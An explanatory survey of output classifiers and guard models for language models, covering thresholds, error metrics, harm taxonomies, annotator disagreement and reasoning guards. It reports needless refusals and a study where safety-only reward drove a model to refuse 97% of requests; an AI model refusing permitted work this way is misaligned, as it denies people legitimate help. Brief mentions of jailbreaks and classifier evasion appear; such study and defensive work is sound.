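# Classifiers that detect harmful or low-quality output from language models

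## What is an output classifier, and what does it do with a bad answer?

An output classifier is a model that reads a language model's output and returns a label or a score, so that software or a person can deal with a bad answer. Companies that run chatbots and similar products place output classifiers between the model and the user, because even a carefully trained model sometimes writes something harmful, false or useless. Developers also call them "validators", "detectors" or "output guards".

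*Llama Guard* (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023) describes a classifier built at Meta and illustrates it with a short exchange. A user asks how to buy a tiger in America, and the language model tells the user to steal one from a zoo. Llama Guard receives this exchange with a numbered list of forbidden categories and an instruction to judge the answer. It returns "unsafe" and the number for criminal planning. When instructed to judge the user's question instead, it returns "safe".

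Llama Guard is a language model, so it assigns a probability to every token it could write first, and the probability of "unsafe" can serve as a score between 0 and 1. Suppose the tiger answer scores 0.92 (an invented figure). The operator, meaning whoever runs the product, has chosen a threshold, and any output that scores at or above it is flagged. With a threshold of 0.5, the answer is flagged and the user never sees it, but with a threshold of 0.95, it goes through.

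### What can follow a flag

The simplest action is to block the answer. Microsoft, which sells access to OpenAI's models through its Azure service, grades text as safe, low, medium or high in harm categories such as violence, and sets the default threshold at medium. When the filter blocks an answer, the application gets an error or a notice that the filter stopped the text. The user still needs to see something, so Google tells developers to plan for blocked answers. It observes that most popular chatbots substitute a fixed apology saying the model cannot help with the request.

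An operator can also try to correct the answer. Guardrails AI's *OnFail Actions*, part of the manual for a software library that checks model output, illustrates the options with a model that has written "damn you!" and a check that forbids "damn". The library can ask the model again, up to a limit the developer sets, with an error message that names the forbidden word. Or it can delete the word and deliver "you!", which passes the check but is meaningless. Redaction works better when the sentence still makes sense without the bad part. In another example from Guardrails AI, a check for personal data replaces a name and an e-mail address with placeholders and leaves the rest of the sentence unchanged.

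A system can also hand the request to a different model. The classifiers on current Claude models can stop an exchange before the answer begins or partway through, and Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* instructs developers to discard any partial text. Developers can then have the same request retried on up to three other models in turn. In Anthropic's own apps, the replacement is a less capable model. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation* says that the user sees a notice of the switch and a label naming the model that answered. If the user has turned switching off, the conversation pauses instead. Anthropic switches to a less capable model because it sets its safeguards by capability, so a request that is too risky for the strongest model may be tolerable for a weaker one. Anthropic blocks some requests outright, such as attempts to extract a model's internal reasoning,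 without passing them to another model.

A system can send a flagged answer to a human reviewer. *RealGuard* (2026) presents a classifier that writes the reviewer a short explanation of each verdict. The paper includes a warning that these explanations may mislead. Review takes time and money, and according to the Alan Turing Institute's *Toxicity Detection*, it is unlikely to keep up with high-volume or real-time use. Human review therefore suits a queue of borderline cases better than a live chat.

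Finally, the operator can log the flag and let the answer through. Guardrails AI has a setting that does this, and Microsoft offers an "annotate" mode for some of its filters that does much the same. Logging is a sensible way to try out a new classifier, since the operator can count how many good answers it would have blocked before letting it block any.

### Input filters, refusals, word lists and reward models

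Several other tools do related work, and products often combine them with output classifiers.

An input filter reads the user's message before the model answers. Artificial Analysis points out in *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency* that this can catch an attempted attack early and save the cost of running the main model. But an input filter has no access to the answer, and it should let the tiger question through because the question itself is innocent.

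Developers also train language models to refuse. The main model writes the refusal itself, and its tendency to do so comes from its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Google recommends adding output classifiers to catch what this training misses.

Hand-written rules are older than classifiers and take less computing power. The Guardrails AI check above, which looks for words on a list, is one example. A list of violent words could easily flag "Thanks, I had a blast! You are the bomb!", one of Microsoft's examples of harmless text. Missing harmful text is a worse failure. *Detectors for Safe and Reliable LLMs* (Achintalwar, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2024) describes a set of small classifiers from IBM Research, one of which looks for dangerous advice in innocuous wording, such as a suggestion to light a match to find a gas leak. A blocklist would miss that suggestion because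 none of its words belongs on one. Rules remain useful for fixed strings, and the survey *Data Security in Large Language Models* (2025) describes recent systems that run rule-based filters, toxicity classifiers and larger moderation models together.

Reward models are the most similar to output classifiers, because they also read answers and return scores. The training procedure uses a reward model's scores to adjust the main model's weights so that later answers score higher. An output classifier acts on one answer at a time without changing the weights. The two differ more in how they are used than in the models themselves, and Achintalwar and colleagues designed their detectors to serve in both roles.

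### Why a separate model

Many companies use a language model through an API, sending text to another firm's server and getting text back. They cannot retrain that model or look inside it. Achintalwar and colleagues give this as one reason to use separate detectors, along with the cost of training and the shortage of suitable data. Their detectors have on the order of 30 million parameters (adjustable numbers), while the language models they check have billions. Many of the detectors run without a graphics processor, and the same detector can be used in several products.

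Developers can also update a separate classifier on its own. When IBM put its detector for implicit hate into an internal tool with more than 25,000 users, it flagged a lot of harmless text. The team generated extra training examples aimed at the problem and improved the detector without having to change the language models.

The third advantage is that a separate classifier's weights stay the same when someone fine-tunes the main model, that is, trains it further on a narrower set of examples. Achintalwar and colleagues cite research showing that fine-tuning weakens a model's built-in safety behaviour, and they call this inevitable. The classifier may still lose accuracy if the fine-tuned model writes differently. The IBM detectors, trained mostly on short utterances, did worse on long answers and on the evasive answers that heavily safety-trained models tend to give.

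However, an output classifier makes every answer slower and more expensive. *Data Security in Large Language Models* adds that attackers can write prompts designed to evade a particular classifier.

### Counting the errors

A false positive is an acceptable output that the classifier flags, and a false negative is a bad output that it lets through. The table gives invented counts for 1,000 answers, 50 of them bad.

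| | Flagged | Let through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad answers | 40 | 10 (false negatives) | 50 |
| Acceptable answers | 38 (false positives) | 912 | 950 |
| Total | 78 | 922 | 1,000 |

Recall is the share of bad outputs that the classifier flags, here 40 of 50, or 80%. Precision is the share of flagged outputs that are bad, here 40 of 78, or 51%. The false-positive rate is the share of acceptable outputs that the classifier flags, here 38 of 950, or 4%. Some evaluators instead report specificity, which is the remaining 96%. Nearly half of the flags are mistakes despite the low false-positive rate, because acceptable outputs outnumber bad ones 19 to 1.

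F1 combines precision and recall into one number, their harmonic mean:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Here it comes to 0.625. Plain accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are right, would be a poor guide because a classifier that never flagged anything would score 95%, only slightly below this one's 95.2%.

Suppose the operator raises the threshold, and the classifier now flags 30 of the bad answers and only 10 of the acceptable ones. Precision rises to 75%, recall drops to 60%, and F1 improves to 0.67, but twice as many bad answers reach users as before. Whether that is a good trade depends on the product. Artificial Analysis suggests that consumer chat and creative tools should lean towards letting acceptable text through, and that clinical tools and child safety should lean towards recall and accept more false alarms. The Alan Turing Institute notes that the people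 affected often disagree about the right balance.

### History: from comment moderation to guard models

Software for scoring online comments came before output classifiers for language models. Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary, launched Perspective API in 2017. Publishers could send it a comment for free and get back a toxicity score between 0 and 1. Jigsaw defined a toxic comment as rude, disrespectful or unreasonable, and likely to make people leave a discussion. In *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) report a peak of 500 million requests a day and list the *New York Times* and Vox Media among the publishers that used the service.

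Researchers then used Perspective to score text written by language models. For a test set called RealToxicityPrompts, they split 100,000 sentences from the web into openings and continuations. A language model receives an opening, and Perspective scores what the model writes next. Text is usually counted as toxic if it scores above 0.5, according to *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* (2023). *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022), a broad benchmark, also used Perspective rather than newer detectors because Perspective's limitations were already well known.

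Jigsaw will end Perspective's service on December 31, 2026, and will not help users migrate, according to its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. Jigsaw says that AI has advanced and that demand for a standalone tool of this sort has fallen.

By late 2023, Inan and colleagues had explained why comment moderation tools made poor guards for chatbots. None of the tools they examined distinguished between a user asking for harmful content and a model providing it. Each tool enforced one fixed policy, ran on a small model, and was available only through an API, so outsiders couldn't fine-tune it. To address these problems, they built Llama Guard, an early example of a guard model, which is a language model fine-tuned to classify prompts, answers or both against a safety policy. Meta published the weights. The forbidden categories are part of Llama Guard's input text, so developers can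 replace them with their own. *ExpGuard* (2026) lists another guard model from 2023, BeaverDam, which a group called PKU-Alignment built from a different Llama model to judge pairs of prompts and answers.

Many more classifiers followed. WildGuard (2024), from the Allen Institute for AI, also reports whether the answer is a refusal. Aegis-Guard, developed from Llama Guard, comes in "Defensive" and "Permissive" versions. *Guardian-as-an-Advisor* (2026) describes IBM's Granite Guardian and Llama Guard 4, which has 12 billion parameters and handles images as well as text. Google's ShieldGemma comes in three sizes. Several recent models, including OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, apply a policy that the operator writes and supplies with each request. Hartmann and colleagues welcome this flexibility but warn that the definition of harm now depends on whoever wrote the prompt, and that few people keep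 careful track of prompt versions.

### Other uses of the same classifiers

A model that can classify answers can also classify other text. IBM used its detector for explicit hate to filter the training data for its Granite language models. Hartmann and colleagues found 29 papers in which researchers filtered training data with Perspective, and 61 in which they used it to evaluate language models. They worry about using one classifier for both tasks. If it wrongly flags a dialect, the filter removes that dialect from the training data, and a benchmark that uses the same classifier will not show the loss.

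Achintalwar and colleagues also propose using detectors for monitoring. An organisation can score a deployed model's answers every month and step in when the share flagged leaves an agreed range, or it can run the same test on an outside vendor's model before buying it. This only works if the classifier stays the same. Jigsaw retrained Perspective without announcing every change, and Hartmann and colleagues report that researchers got different results when they rescored the same RealToxicityPrompts text with a later version. About 10,000 prompts went from toxic to non-toxic and 232 went the other way, a net fall of 49% in the number of toxic prompts. Rescoring also changed the ranking of the 37 models in the toxicity part of *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models*.

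## Which behaviours do these classifiers look for?

Each of the ten detectors in IBM Research's library looks for one behaviour. Achintalwar and colleagues sort the ten into four families: hateful and discriminatory language, breaches of norms or context, information hazards, and deceptive or harmful language. A guard model usually covers a list of categories at once, and every maker has its own list.

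### Hateful and discriminatory language

IBM's explicit-hate detector flags open hatred, abuse and profanity, so "you useless idiot" would count. Implicit hate contains no open insult. A mild case is "She speaks very well for someone from that part of town", which presupposes a low opinion of the neighbourhood. The stigma detector flags text that might perpetuate discrimination against people with a particular characteristic. IBM's example is a speaker who turned down a babysitter because of her facial scars.

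The same family includes a detector for ambiguous pronouns. If a text mentions a CEO and an assistant and then uses "she", the pronoun could refer to either. IBM's team worries that this ambiguity will lead to biased text later on, even though the sentence itself insults nobody.

### Dangerous and private content

IBM's covert-safety detector flags innocuous-sounding advice that could injure someone, such as advice involving a lit match and a gas leak. Its companion detects jailbreaks, which are prompts written to trick a model into giving a forbidden answer, so it needs the user's message as input.

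None of the ten detectors is dedicated to sexual content, self-harm, openly criminal instructions or personal data, but guard models do cover these. The Qwen Team's *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes a family of guard models from Alibaba and defines eight categories for answers. The sexual category covers any sexual imagery, reference or description of people, so it would include a bedroom scene in a romance. The self-harm category includes encouragement of dangerous activities, such as telling a user to dive into a quarry lake of unknown depth. Two other categories cover violent acts and non-violent crimes, and instructions for shoplifting would fall under non-violent crimes.

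Qwen3Guard's category for personal data covers unauthorised disclosure of things like addresses, medical records and passwords. An answer that gives a private person's home address is a typical case. The classifier can detect the address but usually can't determine whether the person agreed to its publication.

Some lists also cover professional advice. MLCommons, an industry consortium that publishes AI benchmarks, has a category for harmful or unqualified advice on subjects such as medicine, law and finance when the answer lacks a proper disclaimer. The answer "Put all your savings into this one share" would fall into this category.

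### Faults of quality

Some classifiers look for answers that are poor but not necessarily dangerous. IBM's unfaithfulness detector flags statements that the material supplied to the model does not support. If a shop's web page lists a closing time of six and the chatbot tells a customer eight, the answer is unfaithful. Checking this requires comparing the answer with the source, which takes different techniques from spotting an insult. The other detector in IBM's information-hazard family identifies AI-written text. It is meant for problems such as plagiarism and is of little use on a chatbot's output, since AI writes all of it.

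Another fault is needless refusal, such as when a programmer asks how to kill a process on a computer and the model declines because of the word "kill". Qwen3Guard labels each answer as a refusal or not, and its middle-sized version reached F1 scores of 0.95 and 0.90 on two test sets for this task. To tell whether a refusal was needless, the operator also has to check whether the question was harmless.

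Refusals need their own label because a model that refuses everything looks perfectly safe. The Qwen Team showed this by using Qwen3Guard as a reward model. When the reward depended only on safety, a small language model's refusal rate rose from 13% to 97%, and an independent guard model rated all of its answers safe. Many of those refusals may have been justified, since the test set held 2,000 harmful prompts and 210 benign ones. But a version trained with a penalty for refusing and a reward for helpfulness refused only 5% of the time. The independent guard rated 98% of that version's answers safe, although a second judge put the figure at 87%.

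Off-topic answers fall under IBM's contextual family. Its blocklisted-topics detector looks for subjects the operator considers unsuitable, such as stew recipes from a bank's chatbot. A related detector looks for breaches of social norms, such as a cheerleader booing her own team.

NVIDIA treats straying from the topic as unsafe content when it trains its guard models. In *AEGIS2.0*, Ghosh, Varshney and colleagues (2025) added 1,080 dialogues from nine domains to their safety data and marked off-topic user messages as unsafe. The resulting model also did better on categories missing from its training list. For example, its F1 on requests for medical advice rose from 0.90 to 0.94.

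### Comparing the lists

The *AEGIS2.0* taxonomy has 23 categories. Twelve are core categories, including violence, threats and profanity, and nine are narrower, including malware and manipulation. The remaining two are "Other" and "Needs Caution". The nine narrower categories came from the people who labelled the examples. When nothing on the core list fitted, they chose "Other" and described the problem in their own words or picked from extra suggestions. The team later standardised these entries.

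The number of harm categories varies between NVIDIA's models. Mozilla.ai's manual page *Nemotron Content Safety* gives 22 for one of them. In *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Moderator*, Singh, Doshi and colleagues (2026) add economic harm to the *AEGIS2.0* list, which brings it to 24. They also point out that there is no community-wide standard for harm categories, which makes it hard to combine datasets.

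The MLCommons list is the closest thing to a standard, and Llama Guard 4 follows it. *SalamahBench* (Abdelnasser, Alharbi and colleagues, 2026), a safety benchmark for Arabic, lists the 12 MLCommons categories. The table compares the MLCommons list with the others for a few behaviours.

| Behaviour | IBM detectors | NVIDIA, 24 labels | Qwen3Guard, 8 categories | MLCommons, 12 categories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
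| Profanity | Explicit hate | Profanity | Unethical Acts | None |
| Prejudice against a group | Implicit hate, stigma | Hate/Identity Hate | Unethical Acts | Hate Speech |
| Help with theft | None | Criminal Planning, Illegal Activity | Non-violent Illegal Acts | Non-Violent Crimes |
| Unqualified medical or financial advice | Covert safety, if it could injure someone | Unauthorized Advice | None | Specialized Advice |
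| Personal data | None | PII/Privacy | Personally Identifiable Information | Privacy |
| Copied books or lyrics | None | Copyright/Trademark/Plagiarism | Copyright Violation | Intellectual Property |
| Claims the source does not support | Unfaithfulness | None | None | None |

Suppose a user asks for an opinion of a film and the model writes, "The ending was damn stupid." Under NVIDIA's list, this answer is unsafe because it contains profanity. The MLCommons list has no category for profanity, so the answer is safe. Qwen3Guard's list puts offensive language under unethical acts, but a mild case could get its middle label. These verdicts are based on the wording of the lists, and an actual guard model might classify the answer differently.

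Some of the differences reflect what customers want. *AEGIS* (2024), the paper on NVIDIA's earlier taxonomy, notes that Llama Guard did not separate sexual content about minors from other sexual content, or violence from hate. NVIDIA split these categories because the distinctions are useful to customers, although broad categories may be easier to predict. A precise category also lets an application tell the user why it blocked something.

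A longer list of categories can also slightly improve the basic decision between safe and unsafe. Ghosh and colleagues trained two models on the same examples, one with only the core categories in its instructions and the other with the full list. The full list raised average F1 from 0.79 to 0.80, but this advantage disappeared once they added examples of refusals to the training data.

### A label between safe and unsafe

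NVIDIA's "Needs Caution" label is for ambiguous text. The annotators' instructions give the example "Of course you want to hurt me!", which could be a joke, a line from a play or a cry for help. An operator can treat such text as unsafe and block it, or as safe and let it through. Ghosh and colleagues counted it as safe for the models in *AEGIS2.0*.

Qwen3Guard's middle label, "controversial", is for content whose harmfulness depends on the context or on whose policy applies. Few training examples had this label, so the Qwen Team used models to label more. They split the data in half and trained two classifiers on one half, adjusting the mix of safe and unsafe examples so that one classifier was strict and the other lenient. They then ran both on the other half and labelled a text controversial if the two disagreed, before swapping the halves and repeating the process. The label therefore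 mostly marks texts that models disagreed about, which may not be the ones people would disagree about.

Qwen3Guard's middle label, "controversial", proved useful because no single boundary between safe and unsafe would have suited both ToxicChat, a test set with permissive labels, and Aegis, a stricter one. On ToxicChat, a version of Qwen3Guard without the middle label had an F1 of 0.71. With the label, and with controversial prompts counted as safe, F1 rose to 0.81. On Aegis, counting them as unsafe raised F1 from 0.86 to 0.91, while counting them as safe lowered it to 0.75.

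Those tests used prompts. In tests on answers, the choice between strict and lenient changed F1 by seven points on one test set and by about four points or less on the others. The Qwen Team suggests that some makers of prompt datasets allow a borderline question because the model may answer it safely, while others would block it before it reaches the model.

### Toxic and harmful are different properties

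Jigsaw defines a toxic comment by its tone and its effect on other readers. Whether an answer is harmful depends on what someone could do with it or how it affects the reader. A politely written recipe for a poison is therefore harmful but not toxic. A toxicity classifier may also flag a harmless history lesson because it quotes a racial slur to explain how a newspaper incited violence.

The two ideas get mixed up in practice. For *AEGIS2.0*, NVIDIA told annotators to label a text "Safe" if it was not toxic, and to choose a category if it was. But the categories include fraud, malware and copyright, and a phishing e-mail can be polite, so an annotator who took "toxic" literally would have labelled it "Safe". NVIDIA also suggested that annotators ask whether the text made them uncomfortable, which is a better test for insults than for malware.

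The word "harmful" overstates what these classifiers detect. *AILuminate* (2025), the MLCommons benchmark, has a taxonomy of hazardous content in answers, but it was not designed to assess the risk of actual harm. For example, a poison recipe copied from a school textbook may add nothing to what a poisoner already knows, and a classifier that sees only the text can't tell whether it does.

### How far annotators agree

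A classifier learns its categories from labelled examples, and people label the same text differently. Achintalwar and colleagues say that a toxicity model's results depend on what its annotators consider toxic. Their evidence includes *Annotators with Attitudes*, a 2022 study by Maarten Sap and others on how annotators' beliefs and identities bias the detection of toxic language.

*AEGIS2.0* reports about 74% agreement among the annotators of a recent guard-model dataset. The 12 annotators, all living in the United States, labelled the conversations without seeing one another's work. Each item received at least three labels, for a total of 86,736. If the 74% is the simple share of matching labels, the annotators disagreed in roughly one comparison in four.

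This happened despite considerable effort to get the annotators to agree. They had written guidelines with definitions and examples, and group training about every two weeks. Project leads re-checked a sample of the work several times a week and sent back corrections with explanations. People from several countries without that training might well have agreed less. Ghosh and colleagues acknowledge that personal views and cultural backgrounds may have influenced the labels, especially in ambiguous cases.

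The labels used to train the classifier don't record most of this disagreement. NVIDIA took a majority vote on whether each conversation was safe, so a two-to-one decision produced the same label as a unanimous one. For the images, prompts and answers that staff labelled for the 2026 model, Singh and colleagues used one annotator per example, followed by a quality check and an audit of 10% of the labels. This costs less, and a checker can catch careless mistakes, but it doesn't show which examples a second annotator would have judged differently.

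### IBM's stigma detector

IBM's team ran into difficulty before labelling began, because there was almost no data for stigma, although datasets existed for implicit hate and covertly unsafe text. The team took stigmas, such as visible scars, from a psychology paper that lists 93. They then gave a language model three to five sample statements and instructed it to write more "subtle statements that showcase bias and stigmas". The team labelled the output by hand.

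Two of the generated sentences show why this was difficult. One was "People from other countries do not have the same values as us." The other described people with intellectual disabilities as not capable of doing "the job". Each lacks context that an annotator would need to justify a label, though both look like clear cases at first. The remark about values could come from a resentful neighbour or from a sociologist summarising a survey, and different values are not necessarily worse. In the second sentence, it is unclear which job is meant, who is speaking, and whether the speaker is quoting an employer in order to criticise him. Achintalwar and colleagues describe annotators filling such gaps with assumptions about how the world is and how it ought to be.

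More examples of the same kind would not fix this, because whether a trait is stigmatised depends on the society and the period. People who live with a stigma may also talk about it in terms that outsiders don't recognise, and sometimes the absence of an expected word is the sign of stigma. Achintalwar and colleagues conclude that it is extremely difficult to label a phrase accurately without knowing the cultural setting and the relationship between the people involved, and that a detector trained on labels made without that knowledge is unlikely to be reliable. IBM nevertheless put the stigma detector into its internal tool, alongside the two hate detectors.

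As remedies, they propose building narrower detectors for particular communities and uses, recruiting annotators with different backgrounds, and keeping a record of disagreements. They also warn that a classifier trained on one culture's view of stigma may serve other groups worse.

### What a written policy can settle

An operator may reply that it can write a policy for its own product without universal agreement. A written policy lets outsiders see what the operator forbids and gives annotators a common reference, and the operator can revise it if it works badly. *AILuminate* allows for such choices by classing sexual content and specialised advice as "contextual" hazards, which a deployment may leave out. A service for adult fiction, for example, might want sexual content. NVIDIA's 2026 guard model accepts a custom policy along with the text it checks.

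This is a good reply to the complaint that someone's values are hidden in the classifier. A newspaper and a children's homework helper should have different rules on profanity, and nobody has to pretend that either rule is neutral.

A policy needs interpretation. Qwen3Guard defines unethical acts as "any immoral or unethical content or acts" and lists examples such as bias and insults, which leaves readers to decide what else is immoral. NVIDIA's annotators had much more detailed guidance and still disagreed.

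A guard model's output may also depend on what the model learned about a category in training. Ghosh and colleagues compared instructions that defined each core category in detail with instructions that only named them. With refusals added to the training data, average F1 was 0.81 either way. They suspect that the names were enough because the underlying language model had already learned about each hazard. The test sets followed other organisations' policies, so the comparison doesn't directly test whether the model follows a definition. Still, an operator that gives "harassment" an unusual meaning should check that the classifier applies it.

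A policy also cannot supply facts that are missing from the text. It may forbid contempt for disabled people but allow quoting such contempt to criticise it, and the classifier must tell the two apart, sometimes from a single sentence. The people a rule affects most, such as those who live with the stigma it addresses, often have no part in writing it.

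## How does a classifier turn a text into a verdict?

A classifier first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and replaces each token with a list of numbers. The model's layers then adjust each list based on other tokens, so "bomb" gets different numbers in a recipe for explosives than in a film review. Developers can turn these numbers into a verdict by adding a small scoring layer, having a language model answer yes or no, or having it write out its reasoning before answering.

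### An encoder with a scoring layer

An encoder is a model that reads text but does not write any. It takes in the whole text at once, and each token can draw on the tokens both before and after it. Google's BERT, from 2018, is the classic example. Developers turn an encoder into a classifier by adding a classification head, a small layer that computes a raw score, or logit, for each label. A logit can be any number, positive or negative.

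*HarmAug-Guard*, a page in Mozilla.ai's manual, describes an encoder with 435 million parameters and two labels, safe and unsafe. A formula called softmax converts the two logits into probabilities that add up to 1:

p(unsafe) = exp(z_unsafe) / (exp(z_safe) + exp(z_unsafe))

Suppose a classifier gives an answer a logit of 1.6 for "unsafe" and −0.4 for "safe" (invented figures). The probability of "unsafe" is then 0.88. The default threshold is 0.5, so the classifier flags the answer.

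Softmax makes the labels compete, which causes trouble with harm categories because one answer can be both violent and hateful. For these, developers can apply a sigmoid to each logit separately:

σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z))

If the logits are 2.0 for violence, 0.4 for hate and −3.0 for self-harm, the sigmoid gives 0.88, 0.60 and 0.05, and the first two exceed a threshold of 0.5. Softmax over the same three logits would give hate only 0.17, so the classifier would miss it.

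IBM's detectors use this design. For each harm, Achintalwar and colleagues gathered or generated labelled examples and fine-tuned a model similar to BERT on them. To reduce the computation needed to run the model, they used neural architecture search, in which software tests many arrangements of layers to find a good compromise between speed and accuracy. The resulting model has about 30 million parameters and keeps 95% of the accuracy of a model like BERT-base, which has about 110 million. It runs 7 times faster on an ordinary processor and twice as fast on a graphics processor. The 5% loss in accuracy can mean a much larger rise in mistakes. If the larger model got 90% of its verdicts right, the smaller one would get 85.5% right and make 45% more mistakes.

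A conventional head has a fixed set of labels. *GLiGuard* (Zaratiana, Newhauser and colleagues, 2026) describes an encoder from Fastino Labs that receives the labels as part of its input. The input lists the task and label names, with a marker before each label, followed by the text. The encoder processes them together, and a small network turns its output at each marker into that label's logit. In one pass, the model can judge a question and its answer, choose among 14 harm categories and identify 11 kinds of jailbreak.

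GLiGuard then applies a fixed rule, flagging an answer if the safety label is "unsafe" or if any harm category applies. On the HarmBench answers, including the categories raised F1 from 0.889 to 0.910 because they caught harmful answers that the safety label had missed. On the other three sets, it added false positives and F1 fell slightly, so average F1 across the four sets stayed at 0.827.

Developers can also attach a head to a model that scores each token as it arrives, or to the main model's internal activations, in which case the head is called a probe.

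### A guard model that answers yes or no

Most guard models are decoders, the type of model behind chatbots. A decoder processes text from left to right and computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary as a candidate for the next word. To build a guard, developers fine-tune the decoder so that the next word is the verdict.

*Shieldstral* (2026) describes a guard model with 3 billion parameters that works this way. It receives a question, such as whether a response promotes physical violence, followed by the text to check. Software reads the logits for "yes" and "no" and ignores the rest of the vocabulary. The score is:

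s = exp(z_yes) / (exp(z_yes) + exp(z_no))

Suppose z_yes is 1.2 and z_no is −0.3. Then exp(1.2) is 3.32 and exp(−0.3) is 0.74, so s is 3.32 divided by 4.06, or 0.82. The system flags the answer if the threshold is 0.5 but lets it through if the threshold is 0.9.

This is softmax again, applied to two words. The score depends only on the gap between the logits, here 1.5, so logits of 5.2 and 3.7 would also give 0.82. This means you can't tell from the score whether the model gave a high probability to some third word, such as "maybe". A score of 0.82 also doesn't mean that 82% of answers with that score are harmful. Achintalwar and colleagues often found their own detectors overconfident, especially on styles of text missing from the training data.

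Some guard models write more than one word. Qwen3Guard writes a structured verdict of about 12 tokens, and a decoder needs another pass through its layers for each token. In Zaratiana and colleagues' speed test, Qwen3Guard's 8-billion-parameter version took 426 milliseconds on a text of 64 tokens. Google's ShieldGemma took 85 milliseconds despite having 27 billion parameters, because it writes only "Yes" or "No".

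### A guard model that reasons first

In October 2025, OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard, a downloadable guard model in two sizes. The model writes out how the operator's policy applies to a text before labeling it. Developers can set the reasoning effort to low, medium or high.

OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) reports a test in which the models applied several policies to each text at once. A text counted as correct only if every label was right. The larger model got 46.3% right and the smaller one 43.6%, compared with about 32% for the general-purpose models OpenAI built them from. Those general-purpose models also reason, so the improvement came from the extra training and doesn't show that reasoning helps.

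NVIDIA researchers Sreedhar, Rebedea and Parisien (2025) tested the effect of written reasoning more directly in *Safety Through Reasoning*. They trained the same 8-billion-parameter Llama model on the same dataset with and without it. Reasoning raised average F1 from 0.832 to 0.841 on standard safety tests, and from 0.845 to 0.878 on two tests with custom policies. Nearly all of the second gain came from one of these two tests, CoSA, where F1 rose from 0.818 to 0.882. CoSA's policies can contradict what the model learned in training, for example by allowing slurs in a game or graphic descriptions in a film script.

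Na (2026), in *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?*, found no gain from reasoning. Na trained a Llama model with 1.2 billion parameters on the data used for GuardReasoner, an earlier reasoning guard. F1 was 0.8135 with reasoning and 0.8142 without. When Na had a guard write its reasoning again for the same input, the majority verdict changed only 5% of the time. This suggests the reasoning mostly justifies a verdict the model would have given anyway.

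The two results are compatible. Na did not try unfamiliar policies and used standard test sets, where Sreedhar and colleagues also gained less than one point. Na expects reasoning to help with rules that have several steps or conditions. *RealGuard* includes a similar comparison on standard test sets at three model sizes. Models trained with written reasoning scored about half a point higher than models trained on labels alone at two sizes and slightly lower at the third.

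The cost of reasoning is easier to measure. The table shows *RealGuard*'s figures for models with 8 billion parameters. F1 is for answers only.

| Guard model | What it does before the verdict | Tokens written | Time per text | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | Nothing | 3 | 29 ms | 0.65 |
| Qwen3Guard, strict setting | Nothing | 12 | 64 ms | 0.81 |
| GuardReasoner | Writes its reasoning | 285 | 792 ms | 0.81 |
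| RealGuard | Reasons without words | 15 | 57 ms | 0.82 |

GuardReasoner took more than 12 times as long as Qwen3Guard and had the same F1. Their training data differ, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning on accuracy, but the extra time clearly comes from writing about 270 tokens of explanation. In a live chat, each check can add a delay of most of a second.

Written reasoning can also make the threshold less useful. Once a guard has written several sentences about why an answer is harmful, the next word is almost certain to be "harmful", so most scores end up close to 0 or 1. Na set each model's threshold so that it flagged 1% of acceptable texts. The reasoning guard then caught 10% of the harmful ones, while an encoder with 395 million parameters caught 45%. The two models also differ in design, so reasoning may not explain the whole gap. Still, an operator that can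 tolerate few false alarms should check how many harmful texts a reasoning guard catches at a low false-alarm rate before choosing it.

Developers can shorten a guard's reasoning or make it optional. Sreedhar and colleagues trained a guard to reason in one sentence, using about 15 tokens instead of 300. It did as well as the full version on standard tests but lost most of the gain from reasoning on custom policies, where its F1 was 0.854. They also trained a model on a mixture of examples with and without reasoning, so that the operator can switch the reasoning off. With reasoning off, it scored 0.847 on the standard tests, better than the model trained without any reasoning. NVIDIA's products offer a similar choice. *Nemotron-Content-Safety-Reasoning-4B Overview* describes a mode without reasoning for fast, standard classification, and the newer guard in NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety*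 (2026) can write a short explanation when the operator supplies a custom policy.

RealGuard feeds its internal numbers back into itself, usually once or twice, instead of writing words. When someone needs a readable explanation, a second model can produce one in about another 245 milliseconds.

OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* recommends the model for subtle subjects, for harms with too few labelled examples to train a classifier, and for uses where a good explanation matters more than speed. OpenAI acknowledges that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still be more accurate. In its own services, it uses smaller, faster classifiers to choose which content its internal reasoning model checks. OpenAI also warns that the model's written reasoning may contain invented material, including rules that differ from the policy it received, so a reviewer should compare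 the reasoning with the policy before relying on it.

### Where the training examples come from

During training, software runs the model on a text, compares the model's probabilities with the correct label and adjusts the weights to reduce a penalty. The usual penalty is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the correct label. In the earlier example, where the probability of "unsafe" was 0.88, the penalty is 0.13 if the text really is unsafe and about 2.1 if it is safe. Confident mistakes therefore change the weights the most, and a wrong label has the same effect when the model is confident and correct.

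The labels may come from people, who are slow and expensive, or from a larger model. GLiGuard's training used both. Zaratiana and colleagues took the safe and unsafe labels from a public dataset, WildGuardTrain, and describe them as human-annotated, but Sreedhar and colleagues describe the wider collection it belongs to as partly labelled by language models. The dataset lacked harm categories, so Zaratiana and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-4.1 assign one to each unsafe text. They call these labels weak supervision because a model generated them.

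HarmAug-Guard is a small model trained to reproduce the verdicts of a larger safety model with at least 7 billion parameters, a method called distillation. A distilled model can come close to the larger model's accuracy while using much less compute, but it may also copy the larger model's mistakes.

Training data for reasoning guards must include reasoning as well as labels. Sreedhar and colleagues gave DeepSeek-R1, a large reasoning model, each conversation and its correct label, and had it explain why the label was right. They read 100 of the explanations and found repetition, rambling and explicit references to the supplied label, so they filtered the set and generated replacements. This kind of training teaches a guard to justify verdicts already known to be correct, but gives it little practice at recognizing when its initial judgment is wrong, which may help explain why Na saw so few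 verdicts change.

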